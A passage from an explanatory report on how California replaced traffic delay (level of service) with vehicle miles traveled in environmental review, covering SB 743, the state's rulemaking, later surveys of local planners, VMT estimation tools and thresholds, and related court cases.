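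| Required mitigation | Build a roundabout; help pay to rebuild the interchange; prepare a traffic plan for construction | None |

The project needed no mitigation under VMT, though drivers at the interchange would still have had to wait. It failed the workplace test, but being within half a mile of good transit was probably enough. Such tests use a project's location as a shortcut and don't measure how far its residents and workers will drive. Nishi Gateway is therefore good evidence that the two measures lead to different requirements, but weaker evidence that the project would have kept driving low.

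Volker, Lee and Fitch studied a larger sample of 153 housing, office and retail projects in the City of Los Angeles between 2001 and 2016. They included every such project whose environmental impact report they could obtain, then applied the state's recommended VMT tests to see which projects could have skipped some of the work.

They found that 96 of the 153 projects could have skipped a detailed traffic analysis. Under LOS, all 96 needed one, and 62 also had to carry out mitigation, such as extra lanes, new signals or programs to reduce car trips. Housing would have benefited most. *Shifting from LOS to VMT would save time, money, and better support* (State Smart Transportation Initiative, 2019) reports that 76% of projects with homes could have skipped the analysis, compared with about 39% of the rest.

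The qualifying projects that included housing proposed nearly 40,000 units, more than a quarter of what Los Angeles built in those years. LOS did not necessarily prevent those homes. The projects had already reached an environmental report, and traffic delay was the sole reason for a full report in only four of the 153. The other 92 of the 96 qualifying projects would have avoided a traffic study and perhaps the cost of a turn lane, but they would still have needed the report. Cities can also keep requiring LOS studies outside environmental review, which would reduce the savings further.

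In another respect, the study may understate the effect, because it could only include projects that someone proposed. If a developer saw the traffic counts and went to the suburbs, or cut the number of homes before applying, there was no report of that for the study to include.

### What level of service is good for

LOS has some advantages, although the California Office of Planning and Research's *CEQA* resource page lists eight works under the disadvantages of LOS and has no heading for its advantages.

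Delay makes drivers worse off. Duranton and Turner note that in 2001 the members of an average American household spent a combined 161 minutes a day in passenger vehicles, and that Americans rank commuting among their least enjoyable activities. People who object to a new building because they will wait longer at the traffic light are usually right that they will. The infill homes in the example delayed other drivers by a total of 4,000 seconds every evening, and a city can reasonably want to know that before it approves them.

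Delay also helps engineers run a road. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume VI* lists delay as a way to judge new signal timings, and queues as a way to find trouble spots, such as a turn lane that overflows and blocks the traffic beside it. VMT is no use for this because waiting adds no miles, even in a dangerous queue that backs up from an exit ramp onto a freeway. More generally, Manville argues that a road with high VMT could be working well or badly.

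This supports measuring delay more than it supports the A to F grade. The toolbox recommends five basic measures for decisions about a traffic system, which include average delay, freeway segments where traffic has broken down and junctions with long queues, but not the grade.

### Was the fault in the measure or in the decision?

One way to find out is to fix the measure and see which problems remain. If engineers counted people instead of vehicles, the bus lane would pass. If they replaced the letter grades with a charge for every second of delay at every junction, the tenth developer would no longer pay for the other nine. In the invented example, the charge would also be higher for the edge homes than for the infill homes. So some of the damage came from the grades, particularly their sharp boundaries.

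The repaired measure would still be a poor guide to where homes should go. In a denser city, a new home often causes more delay than one at the edge because there are more people around to be delayed, so the easiest way to avoid delaying anyone is still to build far away from them. Delay is also a poor measure of pollution. Lee's slides break greenhouse gas emissions from driving into three factors: the carbon in the fuel, the energy used per mile and the number of miles. Smoother traffic can lower the energy used per mile, but if a wider road cuts it by 5% and adds 10% more miles, emissions rise by 4.5%, since 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045.

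For environmental review, then, most of the fault was in choosing delay as the test. Manville has strong objections to VMT, but he still thinks that for many development projects it almost certainly measures the harm to others better than LOS did.

LOS can also be defended on the grounds that delay was itself a harm. In 1974, a California appeals court held in *City of Orange v. Valenti* that adverse effects on traffic circulation could be significant environmental impacts. On that view, agencies were supposed to protect people from congestion too, and LOS measured it fairly directly rather than serving as a bad proxy for pollution. Whether a longer wait at a traffic light belongs with dirty air and lost habitat depends on what environmental law is for, which traffic data can't settle. But as long as the law counted congestion as an environmental effect, an angry neighbor could argue in court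 that a city had ignored it.

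## How did California remove level of service from environmental review?

In 1973 San Francisco adopted a "transit first" policy, which gives buses, cyclists and pedestrians priority over cars. The city also used level of service (LOS) in environmental review, where a grade of E or worse for cars generally counted as a significant impact. The two conflicted whenever the city wanted to turn a traffic lane over to buses or bicycles, and LOS often took precedence.

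In the early 1990s, city engineers told bicycle advocates that the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) required the use of level of service (LOS), according to *Paradise LOSt (Part I)* (2009), part of a series by Streetsblog San Francisco, a news site that favors transit and cycling. The act didn't require it, but courts had upheld the custom many times.

The city's Board of Supervisors eventually called for a study. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Strategic Analysis Report on Transportation System Level of Service (LOS) Methodologies* (2003) pointed out that the Planning Commission had never formally adopted the thresholds the city was using. People who proposed bicycle lanes expected that removing a traffic lane would trigger further review, which could easily cost more than the bicycle lane. The city's grade for pedestrians measured crowding, so an empty sidewalk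 scored well even if people avoided it because it was dangerous. The authority recommended new thresholds and better measures for other kinds of travel, but did not recommend getting rid of LOS.

### The bicycle plan lawsuit

In July 2005 a local blogger, Rob Anderson, and two associations that opposed San Francisco's bicycle policies sued to stop the city's bicycle plan. They argued that the plan needed a full environmental review, partly because replacing traffic lanes with bicycle lanes could worsen congestion. In June 2006 a judge barred the city from carrying out the plan until it finished the review. The City Attorney won permission in 2008 to make some safety changes. Another judge lifted much of the ban in November 2009 and the rest in August 2010, when he found that the city had complied with CEQA, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Bike plan injunction is lifted* (2010).

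San Francisco finished 17 bicycle lane projects in the following year, the city reported in *Mayor Lee Announces 50% milestone in San Francisco's Bike Network Expansion* (2011). The review had found no reason to abandon the plan, but it took four years and, according to Streetsblog USA's *California Has Officially Ditched Car-Centric 'Level of Service'*, cost more than carrying out the plan would.

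LOS also stopped projects that nobody sued over. Andy Thornley of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition told Atlantic Cities in 2011 that a review could raise the cost of a bicycle lane from between $20,000 and $40,000 to $200,000, and extend the work from a month or two to two or three years. Public agencies often gave up before the review started. Thornley was campaigning against LOS, so his figures may be high, but the transportation authority had described the same problem in 2003.

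### Why the city could not finish the job

In 2004 the authority set up a working group, which proposed counting the car trips that a project would add. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Paradise LOSt (Part II)* (2009) explains that even one new trip would count as an impact. The developer would pay a fee for each new trip, and the money would ideally be spent on improving transit, cycling and walking. A bicycle lane adds no car trips, so it would pass environmental review automatically.

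The Bicycle Coalition argued that the city could take a simpler approach and stop treating a queue at a traffic light as environmental harm. A court had already allowed this for parking in a 2002 case about a San Francisco shopping mall. It held that hunting for a parking space was a social inconvenience, though any resulting air pollution could still count as environmental harm. Supporters of the new measure thought that after three decades of court decisions on LOS, the city needed a replacement for it.

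The replacement took a long time because the city had to justify the fee. It sought a consultant for the necessary study in December 2008 and expected results within about a year, but was still waiting at the end of 2011. It then had to hold a hearing, carry out an environmental review of the new metric and pass an ordinance.

Jason Henderson, a geographer at San Francisco State University, studied this campaign in *Level of service* (2011) and found that it had met significant obstacles. He told Atlantic Cities that LOS was the "incumbent" and that the political process required its critics to disprove it. He also feared that opponents would use the legal precedents for LOS to sue a city that dropped it.

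The risk did not stop San Jose, which in 2005 adopted a policy of ignoring poor level of service grades for cars in areas where it wanted more transit, cycling and walking. But that policy made an exception for parts of the city, while San Francisco was trying to replace the metric altogether.

### Climate law gives the state a reason

In 2006 California passed Assembly Bill 32 (AB 32), which required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. Driving was an obvious target. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research's *Updating Transportation Impacts Analysis in the CEQA Guidelines* (2014) attributes 36% of the state's greenhouse gas emissions to driving, which it puts at about 332 billion miles a year.

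Senate Bill 375 (SB 375), passed in 2008, brought land use into the state's climate policy. AB 32 had set no rules on where to build homes, and the state could have relied entirely on cleaner cars and fuels. SB 375 required each metropolitan region to plan housing and transport together to meet an emissions target, and homes that fitted the plan could get a lighter environmental review. But if a region planned for apartments beside a station to reduce driving, the city could still find that the apartments harmed the environment by delaying drivers.

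In January 2009, the Governor's Office of Planning and Research (OPR), which drafts changes to the CEQA guidelines, tried to address the contradiction while revising the guidelines to cover greenhouse gases. It proposed giving LOS less emphasis and drawing attention to vehicle miles traveled (VMT). OPR official Terry Roberts said in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Paradise LOSt (Part III)* (2009) that local governments and environmental groups had complained for months that LOS was an obstacle to better planning, but she warned that there was no widespread agreement on removing it.

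The revision the state's Natural Resources Agency proposed that October was weaker. Streetsblog San Francisco's *CA Poised to Reform Auto-Centric Level of Service Environmental Rules* (2009) reproduces the new wording of the state's sample checklist. The revision replaced a question about whether a project would exceed the capacity of the road system with one about whether it would conflict with a local plan or policy for measuring how well the system worked, including for pedestrians and transit. Another question still mentioned the LOS standards in county congestion programs.

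This change let cities stop using LOS but gave them little reason to. If a city's general plan still called for a D at every junction, the city still had to use LOS to answer the new question. In late 2013 OPR found that many jurisdictions were still using LOS or similar measures of delay.

### A basketball arena and a clause about delay

Darrell Steinberg, the Sacramento Democrat who had written SB 375, led the state senate in 2013 and made CEQA reform one of his priorities. His main bill that year was SB 731. According to the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2013), it followed months of negotiation with business, environmental and labor groups, and an earlier version had passed the senate 39 to 0. The bill covered lawsuits, public notices, planning grants and much else. It would also have stopped agencies from treating driver delay as a significant impact within half a mile of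 a major transit stop.

SB 731 stalled in September, at the end of the legislative session. Steinberg then moved some of its provisions into SB 743, a bill to speed up construction of a downtown arena for the Sacramento Kings basketball team. The law firm JMBM's *Last-Minute CEQA Bill Brings Significant Changes for Major Infrastructure Projects* (2013) attributes the bill mainly to Steinberg's promise to the commissioner of the National Basketball Association to streamline the arena's approval. The bill had six Democratic and three Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *CA SB743* (2013), and the governor signed it on September 27.

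The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 743* (2013) offered something to several groups. Courts had to try to resolve lawsuits against the arena within 270 days and could stop construction only in narrow circumstances. For developers of homes and workplaces on infill sites near transit, a parking shortage or a building's appearance no longer counted as a significant impact. Some projects that followed an already reviewed local plan became exempt from CEQA. Environmental groups got a new traffic test that had to promote lower emissions, more ways to travel and a mix of land uses.

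The bill also required that VMT per person attending a basketball game at the arena be no more than 85% of the baseline. Legislators used VMT as a legal test for one building before OPR chose it for the rest of the state.

The most important clause applied once the state certified new guidelines. After that, delay described solely by LOS or similar measures "shall not be considered a significant impact on the environment", except in places the guidelines specifically identified.

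SB 743 went further than SB 731, which as late as September 9 removed delay from environmental review only in areas near transit. SB 743 removed it everywhere except where the state chose to restore it. The legislature required OPR to write new criteria only for areas near transit, but let it write them for other areas too.

The difference would have been easy to miss. The new chapter of the law was still called "Modernization of Transportation Analysis for Transit-Oriented Infill Projects", and the official summary of the bill mentioned new traffic criteria only near transit. The law firm JMBM thought the bill would affect a narrow group of projects. Another firm, Cox Castle, wrote in *In with a Roar, Out with a Meow* (2013) that the bill's infill provisions covered only limited areas or types of project, which substantially reduced their impact. The bill's apparently narrow scope may have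 helped it pass, though there is no direct evidence that opponents overlooked the clause.

### What the law left alone

The word "solely" limited the clause to delay itself. Agencies still had to study the air pollution, noise and safety problems that traffic causes. For example, if a project would make a queue back up onto a freeway, agencies could still count the danger of a crash, but not the delay.

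Cities could still use LOS outside environmental review. This made the change easier to accept, because councils didn't have to rewrite their plans or recalculate their developer fees.

SB 743 also made a smaller change to the county congestion programs of 1990. A 2002 law had let cities exempt streets in designated infill zones from the programs' LOS standards, but cities could not create new zones after 2009, and a zone lapsed if nobody completed a project there within four years. The bill removed both limits for areas near transit.

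The legislature left the choice of replacement metric to OPR, listing VMT, VMT per person and two ways of counting car trips as possibilities. This spared legislators a technical argument in the last days of the session, but OPR then had to have that argument with others.

### Nearly seven years to write and phase in a rule

| Date | Step | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | OPR compares possible metrics | Nothing in law, but OPR says it will look for metrics that work statewide |
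| August 2014 | First draft | Proposes VMT for buildings and roads |
| January 2016 | Second draft | Opens another round of public comment |
| November 2017 | Proposal for formal rulemaking | Lets agencies choose the measure for many road projects |
| December 2018 | Natural Resources Agency adopts the guidelines | Delay stops counting, but VMT is optional |
| July 1, 2020 | Deadline | VMT becomes mandatory for new reviews of buildings |

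The Governor's Office of Planning and Research (OPR) explained why it wanted the change to apply statewide in its *Preliminary Evaluation of Alternative Methods of Transportation Analysis* (2013). Legislators had dropped earlier wording that confined the change to certain projects and places, and OPR concluded that they intended the new criteria to apply broadly. OPR chose vehicle miles traveled (VMT) partly because miles driven are related to many other harms, and partly because California agencies were already using VMT to study air quality.

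In the 2014 draft, OPR suggested that a project might have a significant impact if it led to more driving per person than the regional average. If a region's residents drove an average of 22 miles a day, homes whose residents would drive 30 might have a significant impact, while homes whose residents would drive 15 probably would not. OPR could only suggest this test, because the law had not authorized it to set thresholds.

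California put the new rule in the main text of the guidelines because it had found that agencies did not consistently follow requirements in appendices. Yet a sample checklist in an appendix had helped make LOS part of environmental review. Agencies were apparently willing to follow an appendix when they already knew how to do what it called for.

The August draft was about a month late. The California Office of Planning and Research (OPR) had received almost a hundred comments on its first paper, according to the planning newsletter CP&DR's *A longer wait for OPR's transportation impact proposal* (2014). The second draft took another year and a half, and OPR accepted comments on it until the end of February 2016 (Garrett and De Santiago Ayon, 2016). By 2020, OPR counted more than 250 meetings with interested groups.

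Several things probably contributed to the delay. OPR had to consult many more people because its proposal covered the whole state and every kind of project. Local staff needed data and methods for estimating miles. The law also split the work between two agencies, so after OPR finished its proposal, the Natural Resources Agency had to hold a formal rulemaking with more public comment.

For road projects, OPR had first proposed judging new lanes by the extra driving they would induce. This could have delayed highway projects that regions had planned for years and expected to fund from a new gasoline tax. According to Streetsblog San Francisco's *After 4 Years, Key Rule Requiring Development to Account for New Miles*, the November 2017 proposal let agencies choose their own measure for road projects already in regional plans. Jeffrey Tumlin, a transport consultant who had long opposed LOS,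 welcomed the proposal but predicted fights over "twenty years of backlogged bad projects". The final guidelines also let the agency in charge of a road project choose the measure.

Delay stopped counting as soon as the guidelines took effect, but agencies did not have to use VMT until July 2020. An appeals court confirmed both points in 2019 in *Citizens for Positive Growth and Preservation v. City of Sacramento*. So for about eighteen months, a city could review a building without having to use either measure. OPR advised that a city did not have to redo its traffic analysis if it had released an environmental document for public comment before the deadline.

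### Who supported the change, and who worried about it

Transit and bicycle advocates, environmental groups and San Francisco's government had pushed for the change before 2013. Some consultants who did traffic studies for a living also supported it. Tumlin liked that developers could no longer treat road widening as the fix for a traffic impact, because it would increase the driving that the new metric measured.

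Builders had conflicting interests. A developer with a site beside a station could avoid a costly traffic study, while one with open land at the edge of a city would face a new test in place of LOS, which similar projects had passed. But some lawyers warned that the change could hurt even infill builders. Holland & Knight (2014) objected that OPR was expanding CEQA with a mandatory new study and mitigation measures that would work against infill, even though SB 743 was partly meant to streamline reviews. Infill developers could also face more uncertainty and legal vulnerability, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra.

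Holland & Knight had a point about the scope, because OPR chose to apply VMT in places where the legislature allowed it but didn't require it. Any new study also gives opponents of a project something new to challenge in court. But the objection is weaker for infill near transit, since many of those projects could skip the new analysis. The warnings also came from lawyers responding to a first draft, and they don't show how many builders agreed.

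Practitioners in rural areas worried about how well the new approach would work, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The department gives no details, but a likely reason is that people who live far from shops and work have to drive, and a county with few buses can do little to change that. Small planning offices might also struggle to learn a new method. OPR replied that towns far from big cities often have short local trips, and that every region has places where a project could qualify for lighter review. This reply is less helpful to developers building on remote roads than to those building in the center of a small town.

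### Cities that moved early, and Caltrans

On March 3, 2016, before the state rule was final, San Francisco's Planning Commission removed delay from environmental review and adopted a VMT threshold. The City of San Francisco's *Background on CEQA Transportation Analysis* gives two reasons: LOS was harming beneficial projects, and the change was "imminent statewide". The city had known about the harm since at least 2003 and had been free to choose its own threshold all along, but the new state law made the switch much safer.

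By November 2017 Pasadena and Oakland had also switched to VMT, and Los Angeles, San Jose and Sacramento were close to doing so. The early switches showed that planners could use VMT in reviews before the state's rule was final. They were a less useful test for rural counties, because the cities involved included some of the largest in the state, with extensive transit and large planning departments. Shortly before the 2020 deadline, the places that had switched contained nearly one-fifth of California's population, which suggests that most of the others needed the deadline to make the change.

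The state's transport department, Caltrans, also changed its approach early. It comments on local building plans that could affect its highways, and cities usually follow its recommendations. These had mostly been for traditional road improvements, based on LOS. In 2016 Caltrans told its reviewers to focus on reducing miles driven and to suggest extra road capacity only sparingly, and it promised them extensive training.

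The guidelines would have let Caltrans keep LOS for its own highway projects, but in a 2020 policy memo, quoted in Caltrans' *SB 743 at 10*, it agreed that VMT was "the most appropriate measure of transportation impacts under CEQA". Besides its concern for the climate, Caltrans treats traffic itself as a pollutant, so a highway that moved traffic from one neighborhood to another could do harm even if the state's total emissions stayed the same. This decision brought state highways under the new metric, although local agencies could still choose a different metric for their own roads.

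### Why did the reform succeed?

San Francisco's transportation authority had set out much of the case against LOS in 2003, and the city was still using LOS ten years later, so better evidence does not explain the timing of the change. Research probably had more influence on what replaced LOS. OPR cited Duranton and Turner's study of induced travel in its 2013 evaluation. If officials had still believed that wider roads would cure congestion, they would have had less reason to measure vehicle miles traveled.

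The climate laws explain more. After 2008, LOS conflicted with the state's own targets as well as one city's transit policy, and SB 743 cites both AB 32 and SB 375. Those two laws also made VMT an obvious replacement, since regions now had to plan for less driving. But OPR had the same climate goal in 2009, when the attempt to reform the guidelines produced only a weaker checklist.

Henderson suggested another explanation in a 2013 book about San Francisco's streets. According to *Street Fight, by Jason Henderson* (Broaddus, 2013), he thought the Bicycle Coalition couldn't reform LOS by itself but might succeed with support from developers who wanted to build compact housing. This explanation fits the passage of SB 743, which offered infill developers several benefits, better than it fits what followed. Developers' interest in infill can't explain why OPR extended VMT to the suburbs, and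 some of the strongest criticism of OPR's draft came from a law firm worried about infill.

Steinberg's role best explains why the law passed in 2013. He wrote both SB 731 and SB 743, which had similar clauses on delay and were before the legislature in the same month. SB 731 stalled after months of negotiation, while SB 743, which also dealt with an arena in Steinberg's home city, passed within weeks. The comparison isn't perfect, because SB 731 was much broader and gave people more to object to. The arena also explains only why a bill passed that September. The clause on delay was ready to include because people had been trying to get rid of LOS for a decade.

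## What happened after California switched to miles driven?

SB 743 took driver delay out of environmental review but let cities keep level of service (LOS) in their own plans, permits and fees. *A New Metric in Town* (Volker, Kaylor and Lee, 2019) surveyed 77 local planners in the summer of 2018, two years before the deadline, and found that many did not know whether their cities would keep LOS. About 47% said their city or county used LOS to set developers' fees, and 40% said theirs did not. Only 3 of 73 expected to rely on LOS alone outside environmental review. The paper concluded that LOS might be less ingrained in local planning than people assumed.

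Six years after the switch, level of service (LOS) looked well ingrained. Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin (2024), in *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?*, heard from planning directors in 94 cities and counties. Of those jurisdictions, 83% still required an LOS study before permitting a project, 79% had not loosened their LOS standards since the switch, and 76% had no plans to.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because their questions differed. The 2018 question was about fees, and a city can require a traffic study without basing a fee on it. Two-thirds of the planners surveyed in 2018 also said that the future use of LOS was still undecided. A 2019 survey that Barbour and colleagues cite was a better guide, since four-fifths of the cities surveyed already intended to keep LOS.

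Only 17% of California's cities and counties answered the 2024 survey, and large, dense cities were overrepresented. Those cities are the most likely to have relaxed their standards, so the share of all localities that still require LOS studies could be higher than 83%.

### What the old grade can still do

Cities can still demand a turn lane because of a poor LOS grade, but some now ask for less analysis. In *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects*, Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy (2023) found that every jurisdiction whose practice they could establish had kept LOS, but that the studies were not always as thorough as before. A planner in one large city told them that a study now typically covers the junctions next to a project, whereas an environmental review would have covered 30. This seems to be a minority practice, since 73% of localities in the 2024 survey used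 much the same methods as before the switch and 15% studied fewer junctions or stretches of road.

Planners had practical reasons to keep level of service (LOS). One respondent in 2018 expected to calculate vehicle miles traveled (VMT) for the state's purposes and use LOS to find the "real impacts to our circulation system". That planner wanted to know where the queues would be, which VMT doesn't measure. Fees were another reason. By 2019, 70% of California's cities charged developers for transport, and only about a third of those had revised their fees to fit SB 743 or planned to.

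### Paying for two measures

Caltrans, which helped pay for the 2024 survey, feared that developers would now have to satisfy both measures. Barbour and colleagues asked planners to compare developers' costs with those before SB 743:

| Cost compared with LOS review before SB 743 | Studying VMT | Mitigating VMT | Studying and mitigating both VMT and LOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 22% | 35% | 9% |
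| Slightly lower | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| About the same | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Slightly higher | 22% | 14% | 40% |
| Much higher | 14% | 21% | 26% |

In most places, VMT review by itself costs no more than LOS review did. But 66% of the planners who answered said doing both reviews costs more than LOS review alone used to. The extra cost comes largely from keeping the old requirement after adding a new one.

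Only 65 of the 94 localities answered the question about combined costs, and the planners were estimating what other people pay. But they set the fees and often have to approve the roadworks, so their answers are probably right about the direction of the change and less reliable about its size.

Combined costs also varied by place and tended to be lower in dense cities, where many projects need no VMT mitigation. A consultant told Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy that, in urban areas, a VMT study and any mitigation cost 5% or 10% of what LOS review had cost. Another interviewee said that cities wanting to speed up building could now do so, while others could still use LOS to keep growth as difficult as before.

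Sixty percent of localities reported no conflict between the two measures when reviewing projects. Conflicts were often over road widening, which can improve the level of service grade but also increase driving. Some changes improve both measures, such as better paths for walking and cycling, or allowing shops near homes.

### Did new homes move to places where people drive less?

If VMT review works as intended, developers should build more in places where residents drive less. But most planners in the 2024 survey did not expect the location of projects needing mitigation to change. Where nearly every site passes the VMT test, or nearly every site fails, a developer gains little by choosing a different site. Planners in cities with room to grow in several kinds of neighborhood were more likely to expect a change.

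*Environmental Policies from Ambition to Action* (Hosseinzade, 2025) compared residential projects that San Jose permitted before and after it put SB 743 into practice, and found a shift toward areas where people drive little. This is the most direct evidence so far that the new metric affected the location of new housing.

A comparison like this can show that permits moved and roughly when, but it is much weaker evidence of why they moved. San Jose had been steering growth toward transit since at least 2005. The pandemic changed where people wanted to live, and the state passed a series of laws to speed up housing in built-up areas. A stronger study would compare San Jose with similar cities that waited until the 2020 deadline. If permits moved in San Jose first and in the others only after 2020, the metric would be a more likely cause.

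The share of permits in low-driving areas can also mislead. Suppose a city permits 1,000 homes a year, 400 in low-driving areas and 600 at its edge. If permits at the edge fall to 200, the low-driving share rises from 40% to 67%, although the city permits no more homes in low-driving areas than before. The 400 households that would have lived at the edge may end up in another county with a longer commute.

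Even a real shift reduces driving only if newcomers behave like the people already living in the area. Ziebarth, Goyne and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Residential Vehicle Miles Traveled at Block Group Level in California*, related driving per resident to density, street layout and transit in about 25,000 small areas. Doubling an area's population density was associated with about 9% less driving per resident in Southern California, but only 2% less around Sacramento. They warn against reading these figures as cause and effect, because their analysis left out income and car ownership and because people who dislike driving may choose dense neighborhoods.

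Hosseinzade also surveyed 133 cities and counties to learn why some adopted VMT thresholds. The odds of adoption were more than 30 times higher in places with environmental advocates on the planning staff than in otherwise similar places without them. For example, if half of the places without advocates adopted a threshold, about 97% of those with them would. The difference in odds may be partly because cities already concerned about driving hire more environmentalists.

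Places where people already drove less were more likely to set strict thresholds. Those thresholds are easiest to meet there, so the strictest rules may have the least effect.

### How planners estimate miles that nobody has driven yet

An engineer can return to a junction a year after a building opens and time the queue, but finding out how far the building's residents drive is much harder because their trips end all over the region. *Q&A* (2026), by the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers, explains that planners need a travel survey, a computer model or a commercial data service even to estimate current vehicle miles traveled (VMT).

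Most urban regions have a travel model, which represents their roads, transit and land use mathematically. Planners calibrate it with household surveys and traffic counts, and it estimates how many trips people make, where they go and how they get there. Planners then add up the miles driven and divide by the number of residents. For a single building, 61% of the localities in the 2024 survey use a simpler tool, such as a spreadsheet that takes its averages from a larger model.

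A good model should predict fewer miles driven if a planner adds a grocery store within walking distance. Fehr & Peers report that many jurisdictions struggle to find a model that responds sensibly to such changes. Commercial services such as Replica and StreetLight estimate current travel but don't forecast it, and outsiders can't fully check their methods.

Many projects never get their own estimate of miles driven. In the 2024 survey, 83% of localities used screening rules, which let a project skip the full study if it is small, near good transit or in an area where people already drive little. Screening takes less work than a full study, but its accuracy depends on the project resembling others of its kind.

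### Fifteen percent below which average?

For housing projects that need a full study, the state advised in 2018 that the impact be treated as significant unless residents would drive at least 15% less than the existing average. The same test applies to offices, using miles per employee. The average can be the city's or the region's, and that choice can change whether a project's impact counts as significant.

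Suppose a region's residents drive an average of 20 miles a day. The inner city averages 14 and an outer suburb 28.

| Invented figures, in miles per resident per day | Apartments in the inner city | Houses in the suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Expected driving | 13 | 22 |
| Limit based on the regional average | 17 (passes) | 17 (fails) |
| Limit based on the local average | 11.9 (fails) | 23.8 (passes) |

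The test favors the apartments when cities use the regional average, but it favors the houses when they use local averages, even though the houses' residents would drive nine more miles a day. A state that dropped LOS because LOS favored building at the edge could therefore get the same result from VMT if each city used its own average.

Cities have a good deal of freedom in setting thresholds. According to Fehr & Peers, a 2022 appeals court ruling on a Placer County project lets an agency use a different threshold from another agency's if it discloses and explains the disagreement. By spring 2024, nearly four years after the deadline, 65% of localities in the survey by Barbour and colleagues had adopted their own VMT thresholds. Another 16% were still working on theirs, and 7% informally borrowed another jurisdiction's.

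The 15% figure is also becoming outdated. In 2022 the state's air regulator set a goal of cutting driving per person to about 30% below its 2019 level. That goal covers existing homes too and depends on other policies, so it doesn't require every new building to come in 30% below average. But cities now have two state numbers to choose from.

The goal behind the metric is also changing. Electric cars weaken the link between VMT and exhaust emissions because they produce no exhaust. In a 2026 Streetsblog California op-ed, environmental planner Sean Noonan argues that if VMT is no longer a reliable proxy for those emissions, environmental review may need other measures. Fehr & Peers reply that electric cars still cause noise, crashes and road costs, and that their weight can make crashes worse. This reply is stronger if VMT is meant to measure the harms of traffic in general than if it is mainly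 meant to protect the climate, which was the state's strongest reason for choosing it.

### Two maps of Los Angeles

California's housing laws increasingly use low-VMT areas to decide which projects get faster approval. The Terner Center's *Aligning Housing with Climate Goals* (2025) compares three ways of drawing these areas. The researchers, Rachel Strangeway and Zack Subin, marked every neighborhood where driving per person was at least 15% below average, according to *How California makes it harder to build homes where people drive less*, a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. The state's method uses regional agencies' pre-pandemic data, Replica simulates travel from 2023 phone data, and LATCH uses a 2017 national household survey.

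By the state's method, 40% of Los Angeles residents lived in low-VMT areas, compared with 62% by Replica's. So for at least 22% of residents, the choice of tool determined whether a builder in their neighborhood could qualify. Eligibility also depends on which average is used. Bay Area residents already drive less than most Californians, so it is hard for a neighborhood there to be 15% below the regional average. Using the statewide average would expand eligibility in the Bay Area by 40%.

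California YIMBY favors making more places eligible, but a tool that does so isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers checked the tools against federal traffic volumes and estimates from Fehr & Peers. Traffic counts measure how many cars use a road but not where the drivers live, so they can't fully establish which neighborhoods' residents drive less. METRO Magazine's *Mineta Report Analyzes VMT Tools for California's Climate Goals* (2025) describes a separate study by the Mineta Transportation Institute, which also found large differences in the consistency and accuracy of VMT tools.

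Subin wants the state to do more of this work. He says in Streetsblog's *Building More Homes Reduces Overall Driving* (2026) that cities can't manage alone and need "high quality data and technical assistance" from the state.

OPR could only suggest the 15% threshold in 2018, but housing rules and a new state fund now use similar thresholds. Changing the number or the tool would therefore change which builders qualify for faster approval and where public money goes. That could make VMT hard to revise, much as design manuals and fees did for LOS, though this is an inference from a few years' experience.

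### Few agencies check the results

Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy found that most jurisdictions paid little attention to monitoring how much driving a finished development caused. If a forecast is wrong, the city will probably never find out, and the next forecast may repeat the error.

It is also hard to forecast how much mitigation will reduce driving. In *Assessment of Options for Quantifying Reduction in Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT)*, Handy and Volker (2024) reviewed 45 ways to offset the driving that highway expansions cause. They describe the estimates as highly uncertain. For several measures they found too little evidence to give any number, though those measures may still reduce driving.

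Transit shows why reductions in driving are hard to estimate. If a new bus route carries 100 extra passengers a day, and 60 of them would otherwise have walked, stayed home or taken another bus, only 40 have given up a car trip. At an average of 1.25 people per car, those 40 passengers remove 32 car trips. The mileage saved then depends on how long those trips would have been. Most transit studies measure passengers, so planners have to assume how many would have driven, how many people each car would have carried and how far they would have gone.

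Handy and Volker also warn that some of the reduction in driving may disappear. If a measure takes enough cars off a road, other drivers may fill the space, as they do on widened roads.

### A court asks San Diego County for evidence

In 2022 San Diego County adopted two screening rules that excused projects from analysis of vehicle miles traveled. One covered projects in certain built-up parts of the county. The other covered projects that would generate fewer than 110 vehicle trips a day, a threshold taken from the state's advice. At nine trips per house, the second rule would cover developments of up to 12 houses.

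Two environmental groups sued in *Cleveland National Forest Foundation v. County of San Diego*. A trial court upheld the rules in December 2023 (San Diego County, 2026). An appeals court reversed that decision in spring 2025, holding that no substantial evidence supported either rule (CEQA Developments, *Fourth District Invalidates San Diego County's Infill and Small Project VMT Screening*, 2025).

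According to Coblentz Law's *CEQA Transportation Mitigation Fees and Other Key Reforms in AB 130*, the court accepted that SB 743 was meant to encourage infill but not that infill always has a small effect on driving. Infill in a sparsely developed county can still be a long drive from jobs. The law firm Perkins Coie says San Diego County needed data rather than assumptions. For small projects, the county had relied on the state's recommendation, which used statewide data. The court found that the county had made "no effort" to develop evidence that small projects there would have little effect, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

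The Climate Litigation Database records that the California Supreme Court declined to review the case. By January 2026, the county was under an order to revise both rules.

Many local governments had followed the state's advice because they thought it would be safe in court, but the ruling made that less certain. The court did not say that small projects cause much driving or that the state's number was wrong, and a county could perhaps keep the same number if local data supported it. The ruling also partly supports the lawyers who warned in 2014 that a new metric would give opponents something new to challenge, although the challengers in this case wanted the county to examine driving more closely.

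### A price for each mile

A developer whose project fails the VMT test can add bicycle parking or pay for bus passes, but neither reduces driving much when the houses are far from a city. In June 2025 the governor signed Assembly Bill 130, which created a statewide fund to offset the driving that new projects cause. The fund pays for affordable housing in places where people drive less.

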